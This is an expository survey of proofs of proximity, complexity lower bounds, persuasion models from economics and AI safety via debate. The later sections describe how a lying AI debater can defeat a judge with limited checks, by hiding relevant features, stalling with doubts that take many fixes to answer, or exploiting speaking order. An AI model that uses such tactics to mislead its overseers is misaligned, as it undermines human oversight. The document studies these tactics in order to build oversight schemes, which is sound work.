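The main protocol of Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson works for every claim in the class NC, meaning every claim that a circuit with polynomially many gates can decide in a number of layers that grows as a power of log n. A machine with very little memory must also be able to print the circuit. NC includes every claim about counts, and some claims that are very hard for a judge to test without a prover. Suppose the ledger lists the values of a function at n points, and the claim is that the function is a polynomial of degree n/2. Any n/2 + 1 values fit some polynomial of that degree, so a judge working alone must read more than half the ledger. With a prover, the judge needs about √n looks and a similar amount of communication.

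Goldreich (2026) explains the protocol in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*. The protocol begins with a method from 2008, published in *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017). The prover claims that the circuit outputs "yes" on the facts. A low-degree polynomial encodes the values in each layer of the circuit. The judge asks random questions to turn a claim about one layer's polynomial into a claim about the polynomial of the layer below, at a random point. The final claim is that the polynomial encoding the facts has the value v at the point z. Goldwasser and colleagues let the judge read all the facts to check this claim.

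A judge who inspects few facts cannot check the equation, because changing very few facts might make a false equation true. The judge and prover therefore run the method many times in parallel to collect more equations. A given string that violates the claim satisfies all t equations with probability at most 2 to the power −t. If the facts are 1%-far from the claim, every string within 1% of them violates it. For n of one million, there are about 2 to the power 80,800 such strings, so with somewhat more than 80,800 equations, it is unlikely that any of these strings satisfies them all. Before inspecting any facts, the judge has thus reduced the claim to the simpler question of whether the facts are close to a solution of these equations.

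To answer it, the judge and prover arrange the million facts in a square of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each row has its own polynomial, and the prover states that polynomial's values in the columns the equations involve. The judge checks that these values fit the equations. Each row must now satisfy its own smaller set of equations, but checking every row separately would take too many looks, so the judge picks some rows, gives each a random weight, and asks the prover to write out their weighted sum. The judge checks that this sum satisfies the matching sum of the row equations, then compares it with the real facts in a few random columns.

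Weighting the rows at random makes it unlikely that their errors cancel. Goldreich proves that, whatever the other rows contribute, at most one weight for a bad row can leave the sum less than half as far from a solution as that row is. Each comparison takes one look per row in the sum. If the facts have 10,000 errors that fill ten rows, the judge has to combine about 100 rows to include a bad one, but then needs only a few columns. If the errors are spread evenly, one row is enough, but the judge has to compare it in about 100 columns. Either way, the judge needs at most hundreds of looks. The judge has to guess how the errors are spread, which adds a logarithmic factor.

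When the number of looks and the number of bits are balanced, this square version needs about n^(3/4) of each, or about 32,000 for a million facts. Arranging the facts in more dimensions and combining rows repeatedly brings both numbers close to √n. The honest prover needs only polynomial time.

The judge can trade looks for communication by choosing a distance η (eta) no larger than ε, and collecting enough equations to rule out every string within η of the facts. The protocol then takes about 1/η looks and η times n bits of communication. For n of one million, leaving out logarithmic factors, two settings give:

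| Distance η | Looks at the facts | Bits of communication | Strings to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 2 to the power 80,800 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 2 to the power 11,400 |

Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson stated their theorem with η equal to ε, so the number of looks is about 1/ε and the communication is about ε times n. Goldreich objects that this gives the false impression that a stricter standard makes the conversation shorter. A judge who tolerates errors of 1% can use either setting in the table, but one who tolerates only 0.1% has to use the second.

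The missing logarithmic factors matter at this size. The logarithm of a million to base 2 is about 20, so a factor of (log n)² would turn 10,000 bits into four million. Sending a copy of the facts would then take fewer bits than the protocol. The protocol's advantage is certain only for much larger inputs.

### When some facts matter more than others

Epsilon-farness counts every entry equally, which may be the wrong measure if people consult some entries far more often than others. Aaronson and colleagues therefore studied distribution-free proofs of proximity. The judge can still look up any entry, and also receives entries drawn from an unknown distribution, such as the pattern of actual use. The facts are now far from the claim if, for every string that satisfies the claim, the facts and the string differ at an entry drawn from this distribution with probability greater than ε.

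The only change to the splitting protocol is that the judge draws the secret position from the unknown distribution. The averaging proof no longer works, because the probability of following a half need not match its length, so Aaronson and colleagues use another argument. If the liar's numbers always add up, the values the liar would state at the ends of all possible paths form a fake ledger with exactly the stated number of 1s. This ledger satisfies the claim, so it must differ from the real one at the judge's secret position with probability greater than ε. A number of runs proportional to 1/ε is therefore enough. Without a prover, some claims about counts need nearly n to the power 1/3 looks and samples in this setting.

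The protocol for NC is harder to adapt. If the distribution covers only 20 positions, every string that agrees with the facts in those positions counts as close, and there are far too many such strings to rule out with equations. Aaronson and colleagues therefore rule out only the strings that are close to the facts by both the ordinary measure and the new one. Solutions of the equations usually differ from each other in many places, so at most one can still be close by the ordinary measure alone. The judge draws about 1/ε random entries and adds their values to the equations. If the nearby solution is far from the facts by the new measure, at least one of these entries probably contradicts it. The judge and prover can then finish with the ordinary protocol.

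This takes about 1/ε looks, 1/ε samples and εn + 1/ε bits of communication, up to logarithmic factors. For a million facts, the extra 1/ε bits make little difference at an ε of 1%, but roughly double the communication at 0.1%. At 0.01%, the judge needs about 10,000 bits, while the ordinary protocol needs about 100 bits with the same number of looks.

Aaronson and colleagues also show that some claims become much harder to verify under an unknown distribution. Suppose a claim requires almost all the entries to be 0 and places a difficult condition on the rest. The judge can ignore the rest under the ordinary measure, because errors there affect too few entries. But if people consult only those entries, the judge has to verify the condition.

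### The best general bounds in 2026

According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Wood, 2026), the best protocol for NC with an ordinary judge is one that Rothblum and Rothblum published in 2020. The looks and the communication are each about √n, so their product is about n. The 2013 protocol had an extra factor that grew more slowly than any fixed power of n, and the 2020 protocol reduces it to a power of log n. Under a cryptographic assumption, no protocol that covers all of NC with a polynomial-time judge can make the product much smaller than n. The number of rounds in the 2020 protocol grows as a power of log n. Aaronson and colleagues note that a constant number of rounds is enough for claims that a computer can decide in polynomial time with limited memory.

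Wood found a more efficient protocol for a judge with a quantum computer, who can query many positions in superposition. The messages are still ordinary bits, and the number of queries and the amount of communication both fall to about n to the power 2/5. For a million facts, that is about 250 of each instead of 1,000, again leaving out logarithmic factors. Under a similar cryptographic assumption, Wood proved that the total cannot fall below about n to the power 1/3, or 100 in this example. Where the true value lies between these bounds depends partly on how efficiently parity can be proved. The best known quantum proof that a string of k bits has even parity, with no tolerance for error, uses about k to the power 2/3 queries and a similar amount of communication. Wood showed that an interactive quantum proof with a smaller exponent would also give a more efficient quantum protocol for every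 claim in NC.

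## What one untrusted prover cannot prove to a judge who reads little, 2013 to 2026

With one prover, a judge can verify any claim in NC by inspecting about √n facts and exchanging about √n bits. Several theorems limit how much a protocol could improve on this. Some are unconditional, while others depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. This difference has mattered more since October 2026, when AI systems refuted a well-known hypothesis about hard problems.

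### More claims than strategies

A counting argument shows that almost no claim has an efficient proof of proximity. Gur and Rothblum used it for one-message proofs, and Wood extended it to conversations of any length. A claim is a set of strings of n facts. There are 2^n such strings, so there are 2^(2^n) possible claims. A judge who reads few facts and communicates little with the prover has far fewer possible strategies.

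Wood writes the judge's whole strategy as a tree. At each step the judge tosses a coin, looks at a fact, or sends or receives a bit. With q looks and c bits of communication, the tree is about q + 2c steps deep, because the judge never needs many more than c coin tosses. A tree of depth D has about 2^D steps with at most about n options at each, so there are roughly n^(2^D) strategies.

One strategy can serve many claims, since the judge only has to reject strings that are far from the claim. To allow for this, take a random claim that exactly 2^(n/2) strings satisfy, and let ε be 1%. A strategy that works for this claim accepts all of those strings and rejects every string more than 1% away from all of them. Each string has about 2^(0.081n) others within 1%, so the strategy accepts at most about 2^(0.581n) strings. It therefore accepts a random string with probability at most about 2^(−0.419n).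 The probability that it accepts all 2^(n/2) strings of the claim is so small that, even multiplied by the number of strategies, it stays close to zero until D reaches about n/2. So q + c must be at least about n/4 for almost every claim of this size. For a million facts that is about 250,000, a quarter of the looks needed to read everything.

The bound needs no assumption and holds even for judges with unlimited computing time. Wood also proves a version for quantum judges. Quantum judges' strategies form a continuum and can't be counted, so Wood rounds each one to a nearby member of a finite set without changing its verdicts much. The same setting then gives a total of at least about 42,000.

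None of this directly shows whether a claim that somebody has named is hard to verify. A random claim of this kind is a list of 2^(n/2) unrelated strings, and for a million facts the list would have 2^500,000 entries. The claims that people could state in a billion books are a vanishing share of the total, and the counting argument doesn't rule out that all of them are easy to verify.

### A wrong seed hidden among many

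Kalai and Rothblum used cryptography to find a specific claim that is hard to verify in *Arguments of Proximity* (2015). A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no feasible computation can tell from a truly random one. *Verifiable Outsourcing of Computation* (Rothblum, 2015) states their result this way: if exponentially hard generators exist, there is a constant ε such that for every number of looks q up to n, some claim decidable in polynomial time requires q times c to be at least a constant times n. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson had already proved the same bound for conversations of two messages and a weaker one for any constant number of rounds.

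The claim is that each of m generator outputs comes from its own seed. It concerns a string with two parts. The first part lists the m seeds, and the second encodes the outputs with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different lists of outputs differ in a constant fraction of their bits. For a million facts and a judge who reads 100 of them, there could be 1,000 seeds of 200 bits each and 1,000 outputs of 400 bits each, which the code expands to 800,000 bits in total.

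Suppose an efficient proof of proximity existed for this claim. An attacker could use it to find out whether a 400-bit string r came from the generator:

1. The attacker picks 999 seeds and computes their outputs.
2. The attacker puts r at a random place among the outputs, with an unrelated random seed in the matching place, and encodes the outputs.
3. The attacker works out the highest probability with which any prover could make the judge accept these facts.

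If r is truly random, almost certainly no seed produces it, since there are only 2^200 seeds for 2^400 strings. Every string that satisfies the claim then encodes a different list of outputs from the one the attacker's string encodes. The attacker's string is therefore far from every string that satisfies the claim, so the judge rejects it with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover says.

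If r came from the generator, some seed produces it, and a prover who knows that seed can talk to the judge as if it were in its proper place. The judge can detect this only by looking at the one wrong seed, which is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Looking at 100 seeds finds it with probability at most 10%, so the judge still accepts with probability at least about 57%. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart.

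The attacker needs no real prover, because it can compute the best prover's chance of convincing the judge by searching all possible conversations. With c bits of communication, this takes about 2^(kc) steps for some constant k. If breaking the generator takes at least about 2^200 steps, c cannot be much smaller than 200. In general, the number of seeds must grow in proportion to q to keep the wrong one hidden. Each seed is then about n/q bits long, so c must be at least on the order of n/q.

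The constants are also loose. Dividing a million by 100 gives 10,000 bits, but in this example the argument rules out only conversations of somewhat under 200 bits. The theorem fixes the rate of growth, which matches the best protocol for NC up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also uses a different claim for each q. The judge has to run in polynomial time so that the attacker can simulate it quickly enough.

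Kalai and Rothblum also tried limiting the liar's computing power. Assuming a strong form of encryption that allows computing on encrypted data, they found a protocol with one question and one answer for every claim decidable in polynomial time. The judge must still read n^(1−γ) facts, for some small constant γ. Rothblum reports that these requirements are also close to the lowest possible, at least for protocols whose security proof has a certain standard form.

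### The same bound for a quantum judge

A quantum judge can query all 1,000 seeds at once in superposition, so the proof can no longer rely on the judge being unlikely to look at the wrong one. Wood instead bounds how much one wrong seed can disturb the judge's final quantum state. With q queries and m seeds, the average disturbance is at most 2q/√m, compared with a probability of about q/m in the classical argument. Keeping the disturbance small requires a number of seeds proportional to q², which shortens each seed to about n/q² bits, so q² times c must be at least of order n. The theorem assumes a generator that is exponentially hard for quantum attackers to break, and it covers values of q below √n by a factor of at least some small power of n.

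Wood's protocol reaches this limit whenever the communication is at least √n. For a million facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, a quantum judge can verify the claim with 32 queries and 1,000 bits, while a classical judge who makes 32 queries needs about 31,000 bits. When the communication is below √n, a gap remains between the protocol and the bound. The version of Wood's protocol that uses the fewest queries and bits in total takes 250 of each, so q² times c is about 16 million, which is 16 times the lower bound. Wood conjectures that the protocol is optimal and the bound is too weak.

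A claim from the Forrelation problem, which is to decide whether one list of signs correlates with the Fourier transform of another, separates quantum judges from classical ones without any cryptography. A quantum judge can test the claim alone with a constant number of queries. A classical judge with one prover needs a combined amount of queries and communication that grows as a fixed power of n, however many rounds they talk.

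### Turning a short proof into a test without a prover

For proofs of one message there is a bound that assumes nothing and applies to claims one at a time. Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish (2020) proved in *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* that an efficient one-message proof always yields a test that needs no prover. Suppose a judge can check a message of m bits with q looks, where q and ε are constants. Then a judge working alone can test the claim, at twice the distance, by reading a random sample of about

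m · n^(1 − 1/O(q² log² q))

facts. The O hides a constant factor, so the exponent falls short of 1 by some small amount that depends only on q.

Now take a claim that nobody can test without reading a constant fraction of the facts. The formula must then come to at least a constant times n, so m must be at least about n^(1/O(q² log² q)). A message whose length grows only as a power of log n is too short, whatever constant number of looks the judge makes. One example is the earlier claim that a list of values comes from a polynomial of degree n/2. (Writing each value in 0s and 1s with an error-correcting code changes the bound by only a logarithmic factor.)

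The bound describes asymptotic growth and gives no useful limit at realistic sizes. With three queries, q² log² q is about 22.6. Even if the hidden constant were 1, a million to the power 1/22.6 is less than 2, so the theorem would require a message of only two bits.

The proof has to replace reading chosen positions with reading random ones. Suppose the judge, after reading a particular message, picks one of 500,000 non-overlapping pairs of positions at random and reads both. A tester who reads each of a million facts with probability 0.178 will read about 178,000 of them, including both members of about 15,800 pairs, which is plenty to estimate how often the judge would accept.

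A judge may read some positions far more often than others. If the judge always reads position 1, the random sample will probably miss it. Dall'Agnol and colleagues show that there are few such popular positions, and their tester tries every setting of them. When the claim is true, the correct setting makes the judge accept. When the facts are 2ε-far from the claim, changing a few popular positions still leaves the facts ε-far, so no setting can make the judge accept often.

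The prover might have sent any of 2^m messages. The sample does not depend on the message, so the tester can use the same facts to consider all of them. It accepts if any message would have convinced the judge. To keep the total risk of error low across all 2^m messages, the tester repeats the procedure about m times, which is why the formula has a factor of m.

Gur and Rothblum had already found a claim that comes close to this limit, namely that two encoded lists both have a nonzero entry at some shared position. The prover names the position in about log n bits, and the judge decodes that entry of each list with q looks. Without the prover, the judge needs at least n^(1−1/Ω(q)) looks, where Ω(q) means at least a constant times q. The exponent is below 1 by about 1/q in this example and by about 1/(q² log² q) in the theorem, and nobody has closed the gap.

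The method does not carry over to conversations. A prover's plan for a conversation must include an answer to every question the judge might ask, so a conversation of c bits allows up to about 2^(2^c) plans. With c at 20, the factor m would be about a million.

### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on proof systems for AI oversight, points to AI-found results that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis says that for any algorithm the exponent must grow in proportion to n.

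The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. An internal model at Anthropic found an algorithm that refutes it on 16 October 2026, without human input, and the company published the result on 27 October as *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Here $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying settings, and its proof has been formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day before Anthropic's publication, also formalized in Lean. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirms that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

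Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves time. On any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, the algorithm tries every possibility, and no computer could store an input larger than that.

Every lower bound that assumes the hypothesis, or its stronger variant SETH, nevertheless rests on a false premise. This includes the standard explanation of why computing the edit distance between two strings takes nearly quadratic time. *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds* uses a randomised version of the hypothesis to derive that deterministic algorithms can replace randomised ones on average inputs with little loss of speed. The derivation is still valid, but the randomised version is also false.

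The counting bound, the Forrelation bound and the conversion of one-message proofs into tests rely on no unproven assumptions, so the refutation does not affect them. The bounds of Kalai and Rothblum and of Wood do not assume the hypothesis either, but they assume exponentially hard generators, and the new algorithm rules out some of these. To check whether any seed of λ bits produces a string r, an attacker can write the question as a 3-SAT problem with one variable for each seed bit and each gate of the generator's circuit. If the number of gates is proportional to λ, the algorithm solves this problem in 2^(o(λ)) steps, so the generator is not exponentially hard.

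A generator with a larger circuit can resist this attack. With λ² gates, the 3-SAT problem has about λ² variables. The attack's exponent grows more slowly than λ² but can still be larger than λ, and then trying all the seeds is faster. Both theorems allow such generators, so the refutation narrows their premise but does not contradict it. More attacks may follow. Guan and colleagues report that the new results also lead to a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, a problem on which much deployed cryptography depends. Generators that rely on that problem can no longer support the bound.

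Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not show that P equals NP. If P equaled NP, no cryptographic generator could exist, and the two conditional bounds would lose the assumption they depend on. If only weaker generators exist, the same argument gives weaker bounds. For example, if breaking a generator takes only about 2^(√λ) steps, a classical judge who makes q looks needs at least about √(n/q) bits of communication instead of n/q. For 100 looks at a million facts, ignoring constants, that lowers the requirement from 10,000 bits to 100.

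## Persuading a listener who can check few facts, 2001 to 2019

The earlier theorems require a judge to be reliable on every possible set of facts. In economists' work on persuasion, the judge, called a listener or receiver, knows how likely each set of facts is and only wants to be wrong as rarely as possible. The listener announces a rule for reaching a verdict, and when there are only a few facts, economists can often find the best rule and list the cases in which it still fails.

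### Five aspects and two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, consider a question with five aspects, each of which favours debater A or debater B. The debater favoured by at least three aspects should win. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the judge has time for only two arguments. An argument reveals one aspect that favours the debater who raises it, and nobody can lie. An error counts equally in each of the 32 possible cases.

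A judge who ignored the debaters and looked up two aspects would be wrong in 10 of the 32 cases. Asking A to show any two favourable aspects is no better, because A can also do this in the ten cases with exactly two. If A must instead show either two of aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5, A still wins whenever A should, because any three favourable aspects include such a pair. A wins wrongly only in the four cases where A's only favourable aspects are one of these pairs.

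The best rule lets B reply, and is wrong in three cases. A shows one aspect, and B wins only by showing an aspect that counts as an answer to it:

| A shows | B wins by showing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A wins with an opening argument if every possible answer to it also favours A. A can therefore win by opening with aspect 1 whenever aspects 1 and 2 both favour A, which is an error if no other aspect does. The same error occurs with aspects 3 and 4. The third error goes against A, who loses when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour A.

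No other rule of this kind makes fewer errors. A has five opening arguments, so at most five combinations of aspects can guarantee a win. A winning pair causes one error but covers three of the ten cases in which A has exactly three aspects, while a winning triple covers one. Two pairs and three triples cover at most nine of the ten cases, so they make at least three errors, two from the pairs and one from the uncovered case. Every other mix also makes at least three. If the debaters have to speak at the same time, the best rule makes five errors on average.

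In the table, aspects 1 and 3 do not answer each other, although all five aspects carry equal weight. People seem to judge replies in a similar way, even though the table looks arbitrary. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two TV channels is better. The opponent has cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student can reply with an equally favourable report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday. Skipping Wednesday would look like an admission that Wednesday's report favours the opponent.

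### One check on a speaker who may lie

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models one speaker, who can say anything and always wants the judge to accept, and a judge who can check one of two aspects. For example, an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker did well in both previous jobs, but has time to interview only one of the two previous employers.

Suppose one worker did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and a third only in the second. The worker who did well in both says whatever gives the best chance of being hired, and refusing that worker is an error. If the employer hires after checking the first job, the worker who did well only in that job could have said the same thing and been hired too. If the employer hires after checking the second job, the same is true of the worker who did well only in the second. The three workers' probabilities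 of error therefore add up to at least 1 under any rule. The same replay argument showed why one prover cannot help much with "every entry is 0".

If the four combinations of good and bad performance are equally likely, the employer must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Refusing everyone achieves that error rate, so neither the interview nor the worker's statement helps.

The speaker is more helpful when the claim is about a total. Suppose each aspect is a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the judge wants to accept if the two scores add up to at least 1. A judge who checks one score and ignores the speaker is wrong at least a quarter of the time. If the speaker picks the score to check, and the judge accepts when it is at least 2/3, the judge is wrong a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this rule is optimal by dividing the possible scores into triples like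 the three workers. With whole scores from 1 to 5 and a pass mark of 7, the best rule is to accept only if the speaker shows a 5. This rule is wrong in five of the 25 cases, because it refuses (3,4), (4,3) and (4,4) and accepts (1,5) and (5,1).

For some claims, a judge makes fewer errors by choosing at random which fact to check. Suppose there are three yes-or-no aspects, and the judge wants to accept if at least two are yes. The speaker names two aspects as yes, and the judge checks one of them at random. A speaker with at least two yeses always passes, and a speaker with one passes half the time. Exactly one aspect is yes in three of the eight possible cases, so this rule makes 1.5 errors on average across the eight. Every rule without randomness makes at least two errors, as many as the judge would make by checking one aspect without hearing the speaker.

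With two aspects, the best rule is never wrong more than a third of the time. Refusing everyone is wrong as often as the claim is true. Checking a random aspect of the speaker's story is wrong at most half as often as the claim is false, because a speaker with a false claim must lie about at least one aspect. At least one of these two error rates is always 1/3 or less. There is always a best rule that needs at most one toss of a fair coin, and the judge has no reason to abandon it after hearing the speaker.

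### When one check reveals everything

Carroll and Egorov's *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (2019) shows that one check can sometimes remove every error. A job candidate has a maths skill x and a coding skill y, and wants the firm to believe that their sum is as high as possible. The firm, which can test only one skill, asks the candidate what fraction p of the total is maths, then gives the maths test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. The firm can then calculate the other skill from the score and the stated fraction.

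Suppose the candidate's skills are 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding. An honest candidate says 75%, and the firm infers a total of 0.8 whichever test it gives. If the candidate says 50% instead, the firm infers a total of 1.2 from the maths test and 0.4 from the coding test. Each test is equally likely, so the average is still 0.8. For any stated fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, the expected total is

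p · (x/p) + (1 − p) · (y/(1 − p)) = x + y,

so lying does not pay. It does not cost anything on average either, and Carroll and Egorov assume that a candidate who is indifferent tells the truth. A candidate who dislikes risk is strictly better off being honest.

The same idea works for counts. Suppose a prover earns one dollar for every entry in the ledger that the judge believes to be a 1. The prover lists the 1s, and the judge checks one listed entry at random and pays nothing if it is a 0. If the ledger has 600,000 ones and the prover lists those and 200,000 zeros, the prover earns $800,000 with probability 75% and nothing otherwise. That averages $600,000, the same as an honest prover would earn. Checking one entry therefore removes the expected profit from lying, but the judge still misses this lie 75% of the time. The proofs of proximity in earlier sections also work against provers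 who do not care about money.

With two skills, Carroll and Egorov prove that a firm limited to one test can learn everything exactly when having both skills is never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose instead that the candidate's salary depends on the weaker skill. When a candidate claims to be good at both, the firm must always test coding to catch those who are good only at maths, and always test maths to catch those who are good only at coding, but it can't do both with one test. The pass-mark problem has the same difficulty. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 together reach a mark of 1, but either score with a zero fails, so even the best rule makes some errors.

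### Debaters who reveal one feature at a time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model of debate between AI systems inspired by an experiment in which a judge sees only a few pixels of an image. In the model, the world is an infinite list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is the value of some function of these features, which is also between 0 and 1. Two debaters who know every feature each give an answer, then take turns revealing N features each. The judge starts with a prior belief about the world, updates it by Bayes' rule on the 2N revealed features, and calculates the expected value of the function. The debater whose answer is closer to this value wins.

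The debaters in this model reveal only true values. Kovařík and Carey justify this restriction by letting the judge check one feature, so an opponent could expose any lie.

If the question depends on at most N features, a debater who gives the right answer beats anyone who gives a different one. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features in N turns, whatever the other does, and the judge then knows the right answer.

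The debate can fail completely when N + 1 features are relevant and the honest debater can reveal only N. Suppose the answer is 1 if all N + 1 features are 1, and 0 otherwise, and all of them are 1. The liar spends every turn on irrelevant features, so one relevant feature stays hidden. If the judge thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2. With ten hidden features, that probability would be 1/1,024. Kovařík and Carey get the largest possible error, 1, by letting features take any value between 0 and 1. A hidden feature then has zero probability of being exactly 1, so the judge remains certain that the answer is 0 until the last relevant feature is revealed.

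Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because the honest debater has to reveal every relevant feature, while the liar only has to avoid revealing them. The judge in the model also ignores that debaters choose what to reveal. A judge who noticed that the liar had never shown a counterexample would suspect that none existed, much as Glazer and Rubinstein's students drew a conclusion from a skipped Wednesday.

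That kind of suspicion doesn't help the judge with parity (XOR), because no single feature is a counterexample. If features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, an odd number of 1s remains as likely as an even number until the judge has seen every relevant feature. With N + 1 relevant features, either debater can keep the judge's belief at 1/2 by revealing none of them. The best answer for both debaters is then 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 in every world.

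A different prior makes the judge confident but unstable. Suppose there are 20 relevant features, all equal to 1, but the judge thinks each has only a one in a thousand chance of being 1. At first, the judge puts the probability of an odd number of 1s at about 2%. When a debater reveals a 1, the probability jumps to about 98%, because the judge expects the rest to be 0. The next 1 brings it back to about 2%, so whoever speaks last in a short debate can win.

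Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting such failures by swapping the order of the speakers. If the swap substantially changes the result, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But the test misses the two failures described before this one, in which the judge ends up with the same wrong belief whoever speaks first.

A liar can also stall by raising doubts that take a long time to answer. Kovařík and Carey add pairs of features to a question, a "problem" and a "fix". The answer becomes 0 if the problem feature is exactly 1 and the fix is not. Both are so unlikely to equal 1 that the pair does not affect the judge's initial belief. If both equal 1, the liar can reveal the problem, and the judge's belief drops to 0 until the honest debater reveals the fix. In a harsher version, each problem needs k fixes. If k is 10 and the debate lasts 50 rounds, answering five problems would use up all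 of the honest debater's turns.

### When partial evidence is enough

Short debates work better when the features are independent pieces of evidence about one hidden fact. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has seen. Both debaters present their strongest evidence, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The judge's remaining error depends on how much more unrevealed evidence one side has than the other.

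If the debaters start with their strongest evidence, the judge can bound this error. Suppose there are 30 pieces of evidence, each debater has shown ten, and the last piece from each changed the odds by a factor of at most 1.1. Together, the remaining ten pieces can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If the judge's belief is now 90%, seeing all the evidence would put it between 78% and 96%.

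The judge can still go badly wrong if one side's case consists of many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose one debater has three pieces that each double the odds in their favour, and the other has a hundred that each raise the odds in their favour by 5%. If the judge starts from even odds and each debater presents one piece per round, the judge favours the first debater by about 7 to 1 after three rounds, but all the evidence together favours the second by about 16 to 1.

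The other favourable case is a smooth question, where the answer changes little when a feature changes a little, and later features matter less. More precisely, changing feature i by some amount can change the answer by at most L times that amount divided by 2^i, and the effects of several changes at most add up. In this version, each argument reveals one more binary digit of a feature, which halves the range where its value could lie. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error after N rounds is at most

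L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With L equal to 1, 100 rounds bring the error below one in a thousand.

The proof needs only one cooperative debater, who reveals a digit of feature 1, then a digit each of features 1 and 2, then of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After n such passes, feature 1 has n known digits, feature 2 has n − 1, and feature n has one. Uncertainty about each of these features can change the answer by at most L/2^(n+1). All the later features together can change it by at most L/2^n, so the total change is at most L(n + 2)/2^(n+1). The n passes take n(n + 1)/2 rounds, which is why the bound contains a square root.

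This kind of smoothness is a strong assumption. When L is 1, all the features after the tenth can together change the answer by less than a thousandth, so the judge knows in advance which features matter most. For the parity of 20 features, L is at least 2 to the power 20, and the formula doesn't give an error below 1 until round 441.

### Claims that an opponent can refute

The failures on "all are 1" and on parity depend on a restriction that Kovařík and Carey want to remove. Their debaters can reveal facts but cannot make claims about hidden facts. A revealed fact is always true, so the opponent has nothing to refute, and it tells the judge about only one feature. A claim such as "all of these features are 1" covers many features and commits the debater to every one.

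Glazer and Rubinstein had already noted that such claims would remove all the errors in their five-aspect problem. Debater A lists three aspects as favourable, and B wins only by showing that one of them is not. A can give a list that B cannot refute if at least three aspects favour A; otherwise any list of three contains a false entry, which B can show. The verdict is therefore right in all 32 cases, and the judge sees at most one fact.

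The same rule settles the claim that every feature in a set is 1, however large the set, just as it settled the claim that every ledger entry was 0. It also makes stalling less effective, because the honest debater can answer a doubt by claiming that all ten fixes are in place, and the liar then has to find one that is missing.

When the debate is about the parity of n bits, one debater can claim a running tally and the other can lead the judge to a wrong step in it, as in the midpoint game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge then needs to read only about log n bits.

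Kovařík and Carey illustrate this with a dispute over whether an image shows a dog or a cat. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. Their claims become more specific until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey consider committing to such claims critical to the success of debate.

In economics, Lipman and Seppi (1995) show in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* that a judge who knows only that the speakers want opposite outcomes can reach the right conclusion even when the speakers can prove surprisingly little. In Glazer and Rubinstein's description of the result, the judge believes a particular speaker unless an opponent refutes that speaker's claim. The opponent must therefore be able to find the false part of a claim and show it to the judge.

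## AI debate with human judgement as a costly black box, 2018 to 2025

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with a game that relies on an opponent to expose false claims. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers, which stops working when the answers are too complicated for people to check. In the game, two copies of the system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The system improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, it only has to give its opening answer, without a debate.

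Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of every fact about both places. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. If Bob can always name a better place when one exists, Alice has to name the best one first.

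Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to show what debate might achieve, and matched types of training to classes of problems. A judge that can work out the answers can train a system on problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A judge that can only check answers can train one on problems in NP, and a judge of a debate with polynomially many turns can train one on problems in PSPACE, as in the 1981 theorem about two opposed players.

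Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, say those below 2 to the power 200. The midpoint game narrows a dispute about the total to a single number in 200 rounds, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. The debaters would need far more computation, roughly 2 to the power 100 steps, or about 10^30, even with the fastest counting method cited in the paper.

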